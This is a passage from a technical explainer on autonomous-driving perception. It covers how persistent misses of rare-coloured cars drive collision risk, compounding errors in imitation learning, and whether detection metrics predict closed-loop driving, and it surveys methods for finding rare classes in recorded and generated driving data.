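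These figures assume a single sensor, no delay between detection and braking, and no other safeguard, such as a separate emergency braking system or an attentive driver. Adding half a second of delay uses up 7.5 metres and leaves 22 frames. This makes the collision risk from independent misses about 30 times higher, though still negligible, and doesn't change the risk from a persistent miss. A second sensor that missed one in a hundred of the cars the camera missed would raise the distance per collision from 200,000 km to 20 million km.

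Persistent misses of ordinary cars could cause more collisions than misses of the rare colour. If the network persistently missed 1 percent of ordinary cars, the ego vehicle would hit one about every 101,000 km, twice as often as it would hit a car of the rare colour. If the network instead missed each ordinary car in 1 percent of frames, scattered over time, the vehicle would almost never hit one. An engineer should therefore measure how long misses last in both groups before giving the rare colour priority.

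### How the vehicle recovers from a miss

Many misses never affect the vehicle's path. A planner typically computes a new path several times a second, so if the detector misses another car in one frame and finds it in the next, the planner can correct the path. If the tracker is already following the car, it can also predict the car's position through a short gap in detections. *Failing to Learn* (2017) uses such predictions to find a detector's errors automatically. If earlier detections predict an object where the detector finds none in the current frame, the detector has probably missed it. The method also compares the two images from a stereo camera, since a detector often finds an object in only one of them. Neither check can find a car that the detector misses in both images and in every frame, because both need at least one detection.

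A late detection can still prevent a collision or make it less severe. At 15 m/s, a car that detects an object 30 metres away can stop in time by braking at 3.75 m/s². If it detects the object at 15 metres, it must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit on dry asphalt. At 10 metres, the car cannot avoid a collision without steering, but braking at 6 m/s² reduces the impact speed to about 10 m/s.

A second sensor offers the best protection against persistent misses, especially if its processing does not depend on recognising a car. *A LiDAR-based real-time capable 3D Perception System for Automated Driving in Urban Domains* (Rieken and Maurer, 2020) describes such a system, which estimates the height of the ground, groups the laser points above it into clusters, judges whether each cluster is moving, and enters the stationary ones in a map of obstacles. A cluster can enter the map without resembling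 any car in a training set, so a pink hatchback or a horse-drawn cart should appear there. But the system discards isolated points as noise, and very dark paint reflects little laser light, so a black car could return too few points for the lidar to detect it at a distance where the camera also has trouble. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (2021) uses a similar map to check a detector's output, on the grounds that only a redundant source of sensor data can expose a missed object.

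The combined effect of these mechanisms can be large. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined published attacks that alter a stop sign so that detectors miss it. The most effective attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time on average against the detector alone, but none of the attacks made a vehicle with a complete system of tracking, planning and control run a stop sign at speeds common on roads with stop signs.

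*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) uses a probability model to estimate accident risk for an automated vehicle at intersections. In the model, this risk depends mainly on how often the driving policy fails after perception has worked correctly. Perception failures matter less because perception and the driving policy rarely fail on the same hazard. This result depends on the assumption that perception failures are improbable. That may be reasonable when averaged over all cars, but it is wrong for a rare class if the network persistently misses half of the cars in it.

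### How errors can compound

The vehicle's own actions can also make later errors more likely. Most driving recordings come from drivers who kept a safe distance, so they contain few frames taken at 54 km/h with a stopped car 15 metres ahead. An autonomous vehicle that has failed to brake receives such frames, and its networks have had little training on them.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this effect for models that learn by imitating an expert. Suppose a drive has T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε per step in the situations that the expert encounters. After its first mistake, the model may be in a situation that the expert never entered, where its training gives no guarantee, and in the worst case it is wrong at every remaining step. A first mistake at step t then leads to T − t + 1 mistakes. Multiplying this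 by ε and summing over all steps gives εT(T + 1)/2. Ross and Bagnell's bound on the expected number of extra mistakes is T²ε. With 100 steps and a mistake rate of 0.1 percent, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per drive, while the worst-case sum is about 5 and the bound is 10.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note that quadratic growth occurs in some problems. They also prove that if the model's mistake rate is ε in the situations it brings about itself, its total extra task loss is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

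For the stopped car, u depends on distance. An expert who took over at 40 metres could brake normally, so a miss before then does almost no harm. At 10 metres even an expert could not stop in time, and one more miss contributes to a collision. Ross and colleagues propose DAgger to reduce ε in situations that the model's own driving creates. The model drives, the expert gives the right action for each situation it reaches, and these answers are added to the training data.

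Errors can compound faster because steering and braking vary continuously. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that in some problems with continuous actions, the model's error when it acts can exceed its error on the expert's data by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the task. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) notes that when actions are discrete, a suitable training loss can remove the harmful dependence on length. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) shows that a model can reduce the exponential growth by committing to several actions at a time, or by predicting the expert's action from older observations.

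These are worst-case results, so they do not predict how fast a particular vehicle's errors grow. They apply most directly to end-to-end models that learn by imitation. In a modular system, a missed car looks larger in each successive frame and usually becomes easier to detect, which counteracts the growth in errors.

### Evidence that detection scores predict driving

Schreier and colleagues found that a simulated vehicle drove better in closed-loop tests when its detector had a higher average score. They trained eight lidar detector architectures and saved each after 36 and 72 hours of training, which gave 16 detectors. Each detector supplied objects to the same tracker and planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The vehicle drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic. The researchers then correlated each detector's average precision with the number of collisions and with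 CARLA's driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

Average precision had an absolute correlation of 0.81 with the driving score and 0.90 with the number of collisions. The nuScenes Detection Score, which also measures errors in position, size, direction and speed, correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.91. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955. Detection scores are also much faster to obtain than driving results. Schreier and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute the detection scores and three days to drive one detector through all the routes.

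The correlation of 0.90 is good evidence for using average scores to choose between generally better and generally worse detectors. With only 16 detectors, its 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.74, which is still a substantial correlation, to 0.97. The true uncertainty is larger because the detectors come in pairs with the same architecture.

The experiment varied the architecture and the training time, both of which affect detection in general. Schreier and colleagues did not break down the results by colour or for any rare class, and they did not compare detectors with similar averages but different weaknesses. Their result is therefore compatible with the earlier calculation, in which two networks half a point apart had very different collision rates. The routes total only about 54 km, so a fault that causes one collision per 200,000 km would almost never appear on them unless someone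 deliberately placed a car that triggers it on the road.

Other features of the set-up probably strengthened the correlation. The vehicle received lane positions and traffic-light states directly from the simulator, so detection errors explained more of the differences in driving than they would on a real road. The training data came from the same simulator as the test. The researchers also calculated each detector's scores from frames recorded during its own drives, so the scores covered situations caused by that detector's errors, which a fixed set of human-driven recordings lacks. They used a single planner, and they caution that another might respond to different aspects of the detections.

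Results are more mixed in studies that score planned paths instead of detections. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected published results for eight driving models on NAVSIM and on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop benchmark in CARLA. The overall NAVSIM score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop driving score, but its component for avoiding at-fault collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. All eight models scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on that component, so it barely distinguished them, and the model with 99.5 came fifth in closed-loop driving. The driving score rewards progress as well as safety, so the low correlation doesn't mean that avoiding collisions is unimportant.

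*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found poor correlations for standard open-loop measures and a correlation of 0.69 for the best measure it proposed. *iPad* (2025) compared 20 checkpoints of one driving model and found that open-loop collision scores correlated negatively with closed-loop performance. The paper suggests that this happens because the recorded vehicles cannot react to the ego vehicle as real ones would. Strong correlations seem to depend on comparing systems that differ a lot on a measure that still has room to vary. A release candidate and its predecessor that both score near 99 percent do not meet that condition.

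### When a model has the information and still doesn't brake

Accurate detection prevents a collision only if the rest of the system acts on it. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure to act on detections in Alpamayo-1.5, an end-to-end driving model from NVIDIA. The model receives camera images and the vehicle's recent motion, writes out its reasoning, and generates a path for the next 6.4 seconds.

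The researchers built pairs of scenes in CARLA that were identical except for a stationary obstacle in the ego vehicle's lane, 8 to 30 metres ahead. In this open-loop test, 58.1 percent of the model's paths ran into the obstacle's outline, as did 65.0 percent at six further sites with different layouts and appearance. Yet a linear classifier applied to the model's internal image representation, given one scene with an obstacle and one without, would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8 percent of the time.

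Cercola and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests in reconstructions of real drives to see whether the model would correct itself as it approached a stopped car. They placed the car 40 metres ahead in 24 scenes. The share of drives with a frontal collision rose from about one in four without the car to about four in five with it, although gentle braking would have been enough to avoid it. Inserting a car might have affected the results, so they also ran tests in which a vehicle already driving ahead in the reconstruction stopped. The ego vehicle had to brake to avoid a collision in 24 scenes. It slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the other vehicle in 13 of them.

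The model's planned speed depended mostly on how fast the vehicle had been going. Removing the record of the vehicle's past motion changed the planned distance roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. The written reasoning had even less influence. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop from 10.4 to 99.0 percent, but changed the planned distance by only 0.41 metres.

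Cercola and colleagues then supplied the obstacle's exact position and guided the path generator towards paths that stopped before it, without retraining the model. The share of paths that ran into the obstacle fell from 58.1 to 14.5 percent, and collisions fell from 13 to zero. So the model could produce a braking path. But the exact position came from the simulator. A version that estimated it from the model's own image representation worked at new sites in CARLA but not in the reconstructed drives.

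The study has limits as evidence about perception. The linear classifier shows that information about the obstacle is present, but not that the model can put a correct box in the right place or that it uses the information. All the hazards were synthetic, and the study did not vary car colour. Two other driving models showed related failures, but the comparisons could not establish a common cause. Still, the results are strong evidence that good perception is not sufficient for safe driving. Piazzoni and colleagues found a simpler example in Apollo, which failed to handle a pedestrian standing in the road even when it had the pedestrian's exact position.

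Ordinary test data would probably not have exposed the fault in Alpamayo-1.5. In 273 moments from real drives with a stationary object near the vehicle's path, 2.5 percent of its planned paths ran into the object. Most of those objects were cars parked at the kerb, and none required braking. Moments that require braking are rare in recordings. In nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, Cercola and colleagues found only a handful of frames in which a moving vehicle was still approaching a stationary obstacle at speed.

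### The curse of rarity

The same scarcity, which Liu and Feng call the "curse of rarity", affects training. In the 2024 published version of their paper, they argue that the problem is that nearly all of the data carry almost no information about the events that decide safety, regardless of the exact shape of the long tail.

Their formal statement concerns the gradient, the quantity that determines how training adjusts each of the network's parameters. Training estimates the gradient by averaging over a batch of examples. Let Y be the contribution of one example to the gradient for one parameter, and let μ be the true average of Y over all data. Divide the data into a rare set B, with probability P(B), and the ordinary remainder A. Liu and Feng define the rarity of B as

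r = −log₁₀ P(B),

so a colour that makes up 1 percent of cars has r = 2, and an event with a probability of one in a million has r = 6.

The theorem needs two conditions. Ordinary examples must contribute nothing on average, so that their contributions to Y cancel out. And the size of a contribution must be unrelated to rarity, which in symbols means E[Y² · 1_B] = E[Y²] · P(B), where 1_B equals 1 for a rare example and 0 otherwise. Under the first condition, setting every ordinary contribution to zero still gives the correct average μ. With both conditions, the two estimates compare as follows:

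variance using the whole batch ≥ 10ʳ × variance using only the rare examples.

The variance per example is E[Y²] − μ² for the whole batch. With the ordinary contributions set to zero, it is E[Y²] · P(B) − μ². Since P(B) is at most 1, the second variance is at most P(B) = 10⁻ʳ times the first.

The ordinary cars therefore make the estimate at least 100 times noisier for the 1 percent colour, and at least 1,490 times noisier for pink cars at the British rate. Averaging over more examples reduces the noise, but the number of examples needed grows by the same factor. With 64 cars in a batch, only about one batch in 24 contains a pink car.

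Liu and Feng say that neither condition has to hold exactly, but the two are hard to satisfy together for a car detector. The condition on size is most plausible at the start of training, when the parameters are random, but the contributions from ordinary cars do not cancel then because the network has not yet learned to detect them. Late in training those contributions nearly cancel, but by then a pink car that the network misses produces a much larger contribution than a grey one it detects, so the increase in noise is smaller than 10ʳ. The network can also apply much of what it has learned from grey cars to pink ones, which may be why Boreiko and colleagues found no general penalty for rare colours. The theorem explains why a network can fail to learn from rare examples, but it does not give the number of pink cars a dataset needs.

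The problem gets harder as the definition of the rare event gets closer to an actual collision. Liu and Feng note that misclassifying an object in one frame may matter little, while a sequence of such errors can be dangerous and is much less likely. They estimate that existing methods for unbalanced data usually work only at ratios below a thousand to one. Pink cars alone are slightly outside that range, but pink cars that are stopped in the ego vehicle's lane and that the network misses for 27 frames are far outside it. As vehicles get safer, they also produce less useful data, because they get into fewer dangerous situations.

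One remedy that follows from the theorem is to train on the rare examples and leave out the ordinary ones. This requires defining the set B and finding its members. In their 2022 preprint, Liu and Feng warn against filling B with crashes alone, because the model also needs near misses to learn how crashes are avoided. For a detector, the equivalent would be to collect pink cars that the network detects as well as those it misses.

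## Finding rare classes in recorded driving data

A team has to find examples of a rare class in its recordings before it can retrain a network on that class or measure the network's recall. Test fleets record far more than people can label. Search methods differ in how much someone must already suspect about the rare class, and any of them can miss an object such as a pink car.

### Listing classes by hand

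The simplest method is to list the objects that might cause trouble and have annotators label them. For an attribute such as colour, the annotators must go back over every car. At ten seconds each, 100,000 cars take about 280 hours, or roughly four hours per pink car found if pink cars are as common as in Britain. A small program that classifies the colour inside each box would take much less labour, but it would fail in poor light, as the annotators of the public datasets did. If the boxes come from the detector, the program will also skip any car the detector misses.

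A list also contains only what someone thought of. An engineer who thought of colour might still forget matt paint or advertising wraps.

Li, Chen and colleagues built *CODA*, a test set of 1,500 real scenes containing 5,937 unusual road objects in 34 classes. Most of the objects are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, but the classes also include dogs, wheelchairs and debris. Each object had to block a possible path of the vehicle or be about to block one, and had to either fall outside the common classes of driving datasets or be an unusual example of one of them. More than 90 percent fall outside the common classes.

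Two of the three source datasets, KITTI and nuScenes, already had labels for some uncommon objects. The researchers chose scenes using those labels, so their selection depended on what earlier annotators had thought to label. The third, ONCE, has a million scenes from Chinese cities, which the researchers narrowed down with a program that needs no labels. The program removes the lidar points on the ground, groups the rest into clusters and draws a box around each cluster in the camera image. It drops clusters that are very small or far away, and boxes that mostly cover background such as buildings or vegetation. It then runs a detector for common classes and deletes every box that overlaps a detection. The remaining boxes contain nearby solid objects that the detector did not recognise. The program ruled out nearly 90 percent of the scenes, and people checked the others and kept 1,057.

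The program would delete the box around a pink car that the detector finds, so it can't be used to collect pink cars in general. It would keep the box if the detector misses the car and the lidar returns enough points. This means it can find the most important misses even if nobody suspects that colour is the cause, though someone must still notice that several of the remaining cars are pink. The program also misses many large objects. On the KITTI scenes, which the researchers had selected without using the program, its boxes matched 45 percent of the large unusual objects at a minimum overlap of 0.5.

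Li and colleagues tested detectors trained on ordinary driving data, and the best reached an average recall of 12.8 percent on CODA. That figure averages over strict and lenient overlap minimums, and the same detector reached 23.2 percent with the minimum set at 0.5. Neither figure estimates how often a vehicle would miss unusual objects on the road, because many of the classes were absent from the detectors' training labels, and for most of the scenes the program had already removed the objects a detector could find.

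### Comparing activations with the training data

A network's activations, the numbers its internal units (neurons) produce for an image, may reveal a rare group that nobody has listed. In *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019) use activations to calculate a commonality score for each image. They use the last layer before an image classifier's output and treat each neuron as either on or off.

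Let cᵢⱼ be the number of training images of class j that switch on neuron i. For a new image x, let αᵢ(x) be 1 if the image switches on neuron i and 0 if it does not. If the classifier assigns x to class j, then

score(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ(x) cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢⱼ.

A low score means the image switches on few of the neurons that are usually active for its class. Suppose the layer has four neurons, and 1,000 training images of cars switched them on 900, 700, 350 and 50 times, for a total of 2,000. The table shows the score for a grey car and for three ways the network might respond to a pink one.

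| Car | Neurons switched on | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Grey | 1, 2 | 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80 |
| Pink, with a rare neuron in place of a usual one | 1, 4 | 950 / 2,000 = 0.48 |
| Pink, with a rare neuron in addition to the usual ones | 1, 2, 4 | 1,650 / 2,000 = 0.83 |
| Pink, with no neuron that responds to colour | 1, 2 | 1,600 / 2,000 = 0.80 |

Only the car that scores 0.48 stands out as rare. Switching on another neuron can never lower the score, so a car with all the usual features plus an unusual one looks slightly more common than a grey car.

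Paterson and colleagues used this method to find a colour group when they tested a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. They showed nine small groups of volunteers the 25 cats with the lowest scores and the 25 with the highest. Six groups said that the low-scoring cats were light in colour, although nobody had labelled coat colour. Random samples of the training images confirmed that fewer than 10 percent of the cats were light-coloured. Light-coloured cats were still over a hundred times as common in those images as pink cars are on British roads.

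The score takes little computation, and a person only has to compare two small sets of pictures. But it finds rare groups, which may not be the groups on which the network fails. When the researchers looked at 25 randomly chosen misclassified cats, light-coloured ones did not dominate. They conclude that inspecting errors would not have revealed the group, but the result also suggests that light-coloured cats were not a major source of errors.

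The effect of adding data fits that reading. Paterson and colleagues added 705 pictures of white and light-coloured cats to the training set and retrained the classifier. Errors on 4,989 test images fell from 526 to 484, but errors on cats fell only from 224 to 222. The remaining reduction of 40 was in errors on dogs. Among the cats with exceptionally low scores, the retrained classifier corrected nine of 19 errors and made two new ones. The researchers do not report retraining with 705 pictures of ordinary cats for comparison, so the improvement may have little to do with coat colour.

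A smaller experiment, described on the University of York web page that accompanies the paper, isolates the effect of rarity better. The researchers trained a network to tell odd digits from even ones after discarding about 80 percent of the images of one digit, and repeated this 30 times for each digit. Making a digit rare caused the network to make 1.6 to 5.1 times as many errors on it, depending on the digit.

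These experiments used classifiers that receive one object per image, so to apply the score to a driving detector, an engineer would have to collect the activations inside each car's bounding box. A related use is flagging uncommon objects while the vehicle is driving, which raises separate questions about what the vehicle should then do.

### Estimating density in feature space

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding rare objects, developed for detectors at the robotaxi company Waymo. For every object that a lidar detector finds, the method takes the activations inside the object's box and compresses them to ten numbers, called features, which place the object at a point in a ten-dimensional space. Rare objects lie in sparse regions of this space, so the method looks for them by estimating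 the density at each object's point.

They do this with a normalising flow, a network that learns a reversible mapping from each feature vector x to a point z. Training adjusts the mapping until the points z follow a simple bell-shaped distribution whose density is known exactly. The density at x then follows from

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det(dz/dx)|,

where the last term corrects for how much the mapping stretches or squeezes the space around x. The rareness score is −log p(x).

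Suppose the only feature is a vehicle's length in metres, and the flow has learned z = (length − 4.5) / 0.5, which stretches distances by a factor of 2. A 4.5-metre car has z = 0, where the standard bell curve has a density of 0.40, so the car's density is 0.40 × 2 = 0.80 and its rareness is 0.2. A 7-metre vehicle has z = 5, which gives a density of about 0.000003 and a rareness of 12.7. A real flow can also use nonlinear transformations, which let it fit several separate clusters, such as hatchbacks and buses.

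Jiang and colleagues distinguish rare objects from hard ones. A detector may be unsure about a vehicle because it was trained on few similar ones, or because a hedge hides most of it. More training data can help with an unfamiliar shape but cannot supply what the hedge hides. To test whether the distinction matters, they trained five detectors from different random starting points and selected the vehicles on which the five disagreed most. They then repeated the selection after removing vehicles that were 50 metres or more away or had no more than 200 lidar points. As a stand-in for rarity, they counted how many of the selected vehicles were larger than 7 metres:

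| How the vehicles were selected | Share larger than 7 m |
|---|---|
| At random | 2.6% |
| Disagreement among five detectors | 13.7% |
| Disagreement, with hard cases removed | 24.6% |
| Rareness score from the flow | 30.6% |
| Rareness score, with hard cases removed | 31.9% |

Removing the hard cases nearly doubled the disagreement method's yield but barely increased the flow's. Removing them could do harm in a search for rare car colours, because Boreiko and colleagues found the clearest effects of colour on cars that were already difficult to recognise.

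The researchers next used the rareness scores to choose a limited number of objects for labelling. They started with labels for 10 percent of the training scenes in the Waymo Open Dataset and treated the rest as unlabelled. Labelling tools are most efficient when a person follows one object through all its frames, so the researchers set the labelling budget at 1,268 such tracks, about 3 percent of those remaining. A person checks the detection with the highest rareness score and, if it is a real object, labels its whole track. The program discards other detections of the same object and moves on to the next until the budget runs out. A stronger offline detector labels everything else automatically, and the original detector then trains on the combined data.

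The reported gain on rare objects is a relative increase of 30.97 percent in average precision for vehicles larger than 7 metres, at a minimum overlap of 0.5. The score rose from 43.6 with automatic labels alone to about 57.1. A detector trained with human labels for all the data scored 60.2, and doubling the budget to 6 percent was enough to match that score.

This is good evidence that the method finds useful training examples, but large vehicles are an easy kind of rare object to find, because anyone can search for them by size. Jiang and colleagues also tried labelling the largest predicted boxes. With the same budget, and without the stronger offline detector, this scored 49.8 on large vehicles, compared with 48.3 for the flow and 35.5 for random selection. Over all vehicles, the flow did better, at 88.2 against 86.5 for the search by size. A direct search can therefore work equally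 well when a team already knows the attribute, and the flow is more useful for kinds of vehicle that nobody has named.

Many of the rarest objects also remain difficult to detect after labelling. At a stricter overlap minimum of 0.7, the detector trained with all the human labels had an average precision of 73.0 on all vehicles but only 17.8 on the 5 percent that the flow ranked as rarest. Faulty labels may explain some of that gap, since the rarest objects included boxes that annotators had drawn by mistake.

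### When the features leave out colour

The flow as Waymo's researchers built it would not identify a pink car as rare, because a lidar detector measures shape and distance but not visible colour. A pink hatchback would score much like any other hatchback. The method also scores only the objects that the detector finds.

An engineer could use a camera network's features instead, but these may also leave out colour. Engineers often vary the hue and brightness of training images at random so that the network learns to recognise objects in any colour. If this succeeds, the network's features for a pink car and a grey one are nearly the same, so neither the commonality score nor the flow can separate them.

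This matters less when the features come from the network under test. Its last layers compute the box and the confidence from those features, so if the features are nearly the same, the detections usually are too. The risk is greater when an engineer uses one network's features to look for another network's failures, for example a lidar network's features to find cars that a camera network misses.

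Compression can also remove colour information that does affect the detections. Jiang and colleagues use principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the features vary most over all objects. Suppose one feature equals 1 for pink cars and 0 for the rest. If a share p of the cars is pink, the feature's variance is p(1 − p), or about 0.0007 at the British rate. A feature that divides cars into two equal halves has a variance of 0.25. If the analysis kept only ten directions, it would probably discard the pink one, even if the detector depends on it.

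An engineer can quickly check a rarity score using the recoloured image pairs described earlier, by scoring the grey and pink versions of the same car and seeing whether the pink one is rated as rarer. If it isn't, searching the recordings with that score will not find pink cars either.

### Searching with words or example images

Once an engineer suspects that colour is causing errors, image search can avoid most of the labelling. Models trained on pictures and their captions turn images and text into vectors in a shared space. The engineer types "pink car", and the program ranks every recorded frame by how closely its vector aligns with the query's. The engineer can also search with example pictures instead of text.

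In *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on driving data. They combined 423,798 frames from eleven public datasets and had annotators mark 90 rare classes, such as firefighters, wheelchairs and boat trailers. People inspected every frame, because a program that preselects frames may leave out the objects that are hardest to find. The inspection took more than a minute per frame on average, and over 7,000 hours in total over eight months. The thirty rarest classes each appear in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation frames.

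The main score is the average precision of the ranking. If a class has three relevant frames and a search ranks them 1st, 10th and 100th, the score is (1/1 + 2/10 + 3/100) / 3 = 0.41. The best text search averaged 14.27 percent over all 90 classes, and the best search by example images averaged 8.31 percent, both with a model called NARADIO. By a second measure, if 100 frames contain the object, the first 100 results of the best text search would include about 18 of them on average.

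Small objects cause much of the difficulty. BLIP-2, another of the models, scored 13.5 percent on the largest third of the objects and 1.5 percent on the smallest third. Retraining it on the labelled frames raised its overall text score from 9.1 to 12.1 percent. Embacher and colleagues call the absolute performance unsatisfactory. They report that a search for medical staff returned ambulances, a search for open bonnets returned cars with open boots, and one model mistook a dirty windscreen for fog.

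Despite its low average, the tool is useful for collecting training examples. In one of the searches examined in detail, for open boots, 88 percent of the first 50 results were correct, and with a prepared index a search of the test frames takes 0.28 seconds. The results are a poor basis for measuring a detector's recall, because the engine is most likely to return large, clear examples, which the detector is also likely to find.

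None of the 90 classes is a car colour, so the benchmark does not measure how well a search for pink cars would work. The confusion between bonnets and boots suggests that such a search would probably also return grey cars parked in front of pink shops. Searching image regions separately should reduce this error. When Embacher and colleagues ran BLIP-2 on boxes drawn around anything that resembled an object, its score for example images rose from 8.0 to 12.5 percent. Such boxes could also include cars that the driving detector misses.

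A team can estimate how many pink cars a search has missed by comparing it with a second search. If a text search finds 40, a colour program finds 30 and 20 appear in both, the recordings contain about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. This assumes that the two searches miss cars independently. Both tend to miss small and badly lit cars, so the true number is probably higher.

### Rating clips by the vehicle's reaction

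Most of the pink cars in a recording are parked or driving elsewhere and have no effect on the ego vehicle. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, select recordings by effect instead. They took more than 100,000 half-minute clips from the logs of Motional, an autonomous driving company, after its engineers had filtered the logs once. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a vision-language model that accepts images and answers in text, received one front-camera frame per second of each clip. Its instructions were to describe the scene, summarise how the ego vehicle behaved, list anything unusual and state whether each unusual element changed that behaviour. It then gave the clip a score from 1 to 10:

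| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Normal driving |
| 3–4 | Something unusual, with no real effect on the ego vehicle |
| 5–6 | A clear reaction, such as slowing or yielding |
| 7–8 | Raised risk, such as strong braking or an evasive lane change |
| 9–10 | Extremely rare, with an imminent collision or a highly unusual hazard |

Clips with a score of 5 or more went to human experts, who confirmed 81.72 percent of them. The experts did not review the lower-scoring clips, so this figure does not measure how many valid clips the model missed. In the finished dataset of 20,000 clips, 81.3 percent score 5 or 6 and only 0.4 percent score 9 or 10.

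Under these rules, a pink car that passes in the next lane gets a low score and is dropped, which saves effort. A pink car that stops in the ego vehicle's lane and makes it brake should score at least 5, but so should a grey car that does the same. A colour search is therefore still needed to find the pink cars among the selected clips.

The rule works badly for the failure that matters most. If the network misses a pink car and the ego vehicle passes it narrowly without slowing, the instructions call for a lower score because the car did not change the vehicle's behaviour, although the model might still recognise an obvious near miss. A team could instead ask whether the vehicle should have reacted, but the answer depends on distances and speeds. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an acceptable number for only 3.9 percent of the numerical questions about scene geometry.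 Lidar measurements would be a safer basis for that judgement.

A search can find only what the fleet has recorded. At the encounter rate assumed earlier, a vehicle meets a stopped pink car in its lane about once every 1.5 million km. A team can measure recall on the parked and passing pink cars in its recordings, but it will probably have to stage or generate scenes where a pink car blocks the road.

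## Searching for failing classes with generated images

Some combinations of attributes are too rare for any search of recordings to find. Suppose one car in 1,490 is pink, one in 50 is a sports car and one in eight faces the camera at a particular angle. If these features are independent, one car in 596,000 combines all three, and a dataset of 100,000 cars probably contains none. Even a single colour can have too few images to divide into groups. In *Revisiting Vehicle Color Recognition in Long-Tailed Surveillance Scenarios* (Orrú, Foggiatto and colleagues, 2026), 34 of the 24,945 images from Brazilian police cameras showed brown vehicles. Sorting those 34 by four viewing angles and three body types would leave about three per group.

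An image generator can produce any number of images of pink sports cars. The engineer has to choose which of the many combinations of colour and car type to generate, and determine whether a detector that fails on the generated images would also fail on photographs.

### Covering arrays

Four attributes with three values each have 3⁴ = 81 combinations. If most faults depend on only one or two attributes, far fewer tests can find them. A covering array of strength t is a small set of tests that contains every combination of values for any t attributes. For strength 2, also called pairwise coverage, nine tests are enough:

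| Test | Colour | Body | Background | View |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grey | Hatchback | City | Front |
| 2 | Grey | SUV | Forest | Side |
| 3 | Grey | Sports car | Snow | Rear |
| 4 | White | Hatchback | Forest | Rear |
| 5 | White | SUV | Snow | Front |
| 6 | White | Sports car | City | Side |
| 7 | Pink | Hatchback | Snow | Side |
| 8 | Pink | SUV | City | Rear |
| 9 | Pink | Sports car | Forest | Front |

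Any two attributes have nine pairs of values, and each test can contain only one of them, so at least nine tests are needed. The four attributes can be paired in six ways, which makes 54 pairs of values in total. Each test contains six of these, and the nine tests contain each pair exactly once. A network that misses every pink sports car will fail test 9.

The nine tests can miss a fault that depends on three attributes. The only pink sports car in the table is in a forest, so a network that misses pink sports cars only in snow would pass every test. The table contains 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values. Covering all 108 takes 27 tests, and covering every combination of four values takes all 81 possible tests. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018), which describes the simulation tool Sim-ATAV, therefore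 treats covering arrays as a supplement to methods such as random testing.

*M³-Test* (2026) points out, for tests of vision-language models, that how the engineer defines the attributes also matters. If "vehicle" is a single attribute with nine values, including "pink sports car", pairwise coverage requires testing each value against every background. That takes at least 27 tests, but it would expose the fault in snow. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that continuous attributes such as distance need discrete steps, and a fault may lie between two steps. The array also does not cover attributes that nobody listed.

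Some evidence suggests that combinations of attributes are worth testing. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) compares a detector's output for four combinations of vehicle type, vehicle colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, with every position unchanged. The errors depended on the combination and did not fit a rule as simple as "the detector misses white cars". Boreiko and colleagues' results also support testing combinations, since the worst colour differed for each body type.

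### PromptAttack

*Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) presents PromptAttack, a method that combines covering arrays with an image generator to look for groups of images that a classifier gets wrong.

The engineer first lists the attributes and their values. For an experiment on minivans, Metzen and colleagues chose 4 viewpoints, 4 sizes, 13 colours, 6 kinds of weather and 15 backgrounds, counting a neutral option in each list, which gives 18,720 combinations. They reduced these to 1,230 with a covering array of strength 3, which includes every combination of values for any three attributes at least once. This is close to the minimum, because colour, weather and background alone form 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 combinations.

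A template then turns each combination into a text prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". Stable Diffusion v1.5 generates 16 images per prompt, 19,680 in total. Testing every possible combination would have taken about 300,000 images.

The classifier assigns each image xᵢ a probability f(minivan | xᵢ) that it shows a minivan. The score for the combination is

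median(1 − f(minivan | x₁), …, 1 − f(minivan | x₁₆)),

and the combinations with the highest scores are the suspected errors. The engineer can also rank combinations by the median probability of a particular wrong class, such as "snowplow". The median keeps a few badly drawn images from deciding the result. BEV2EGO, the method used for the colour comparison earlier, applies the same kind of score to detectors.

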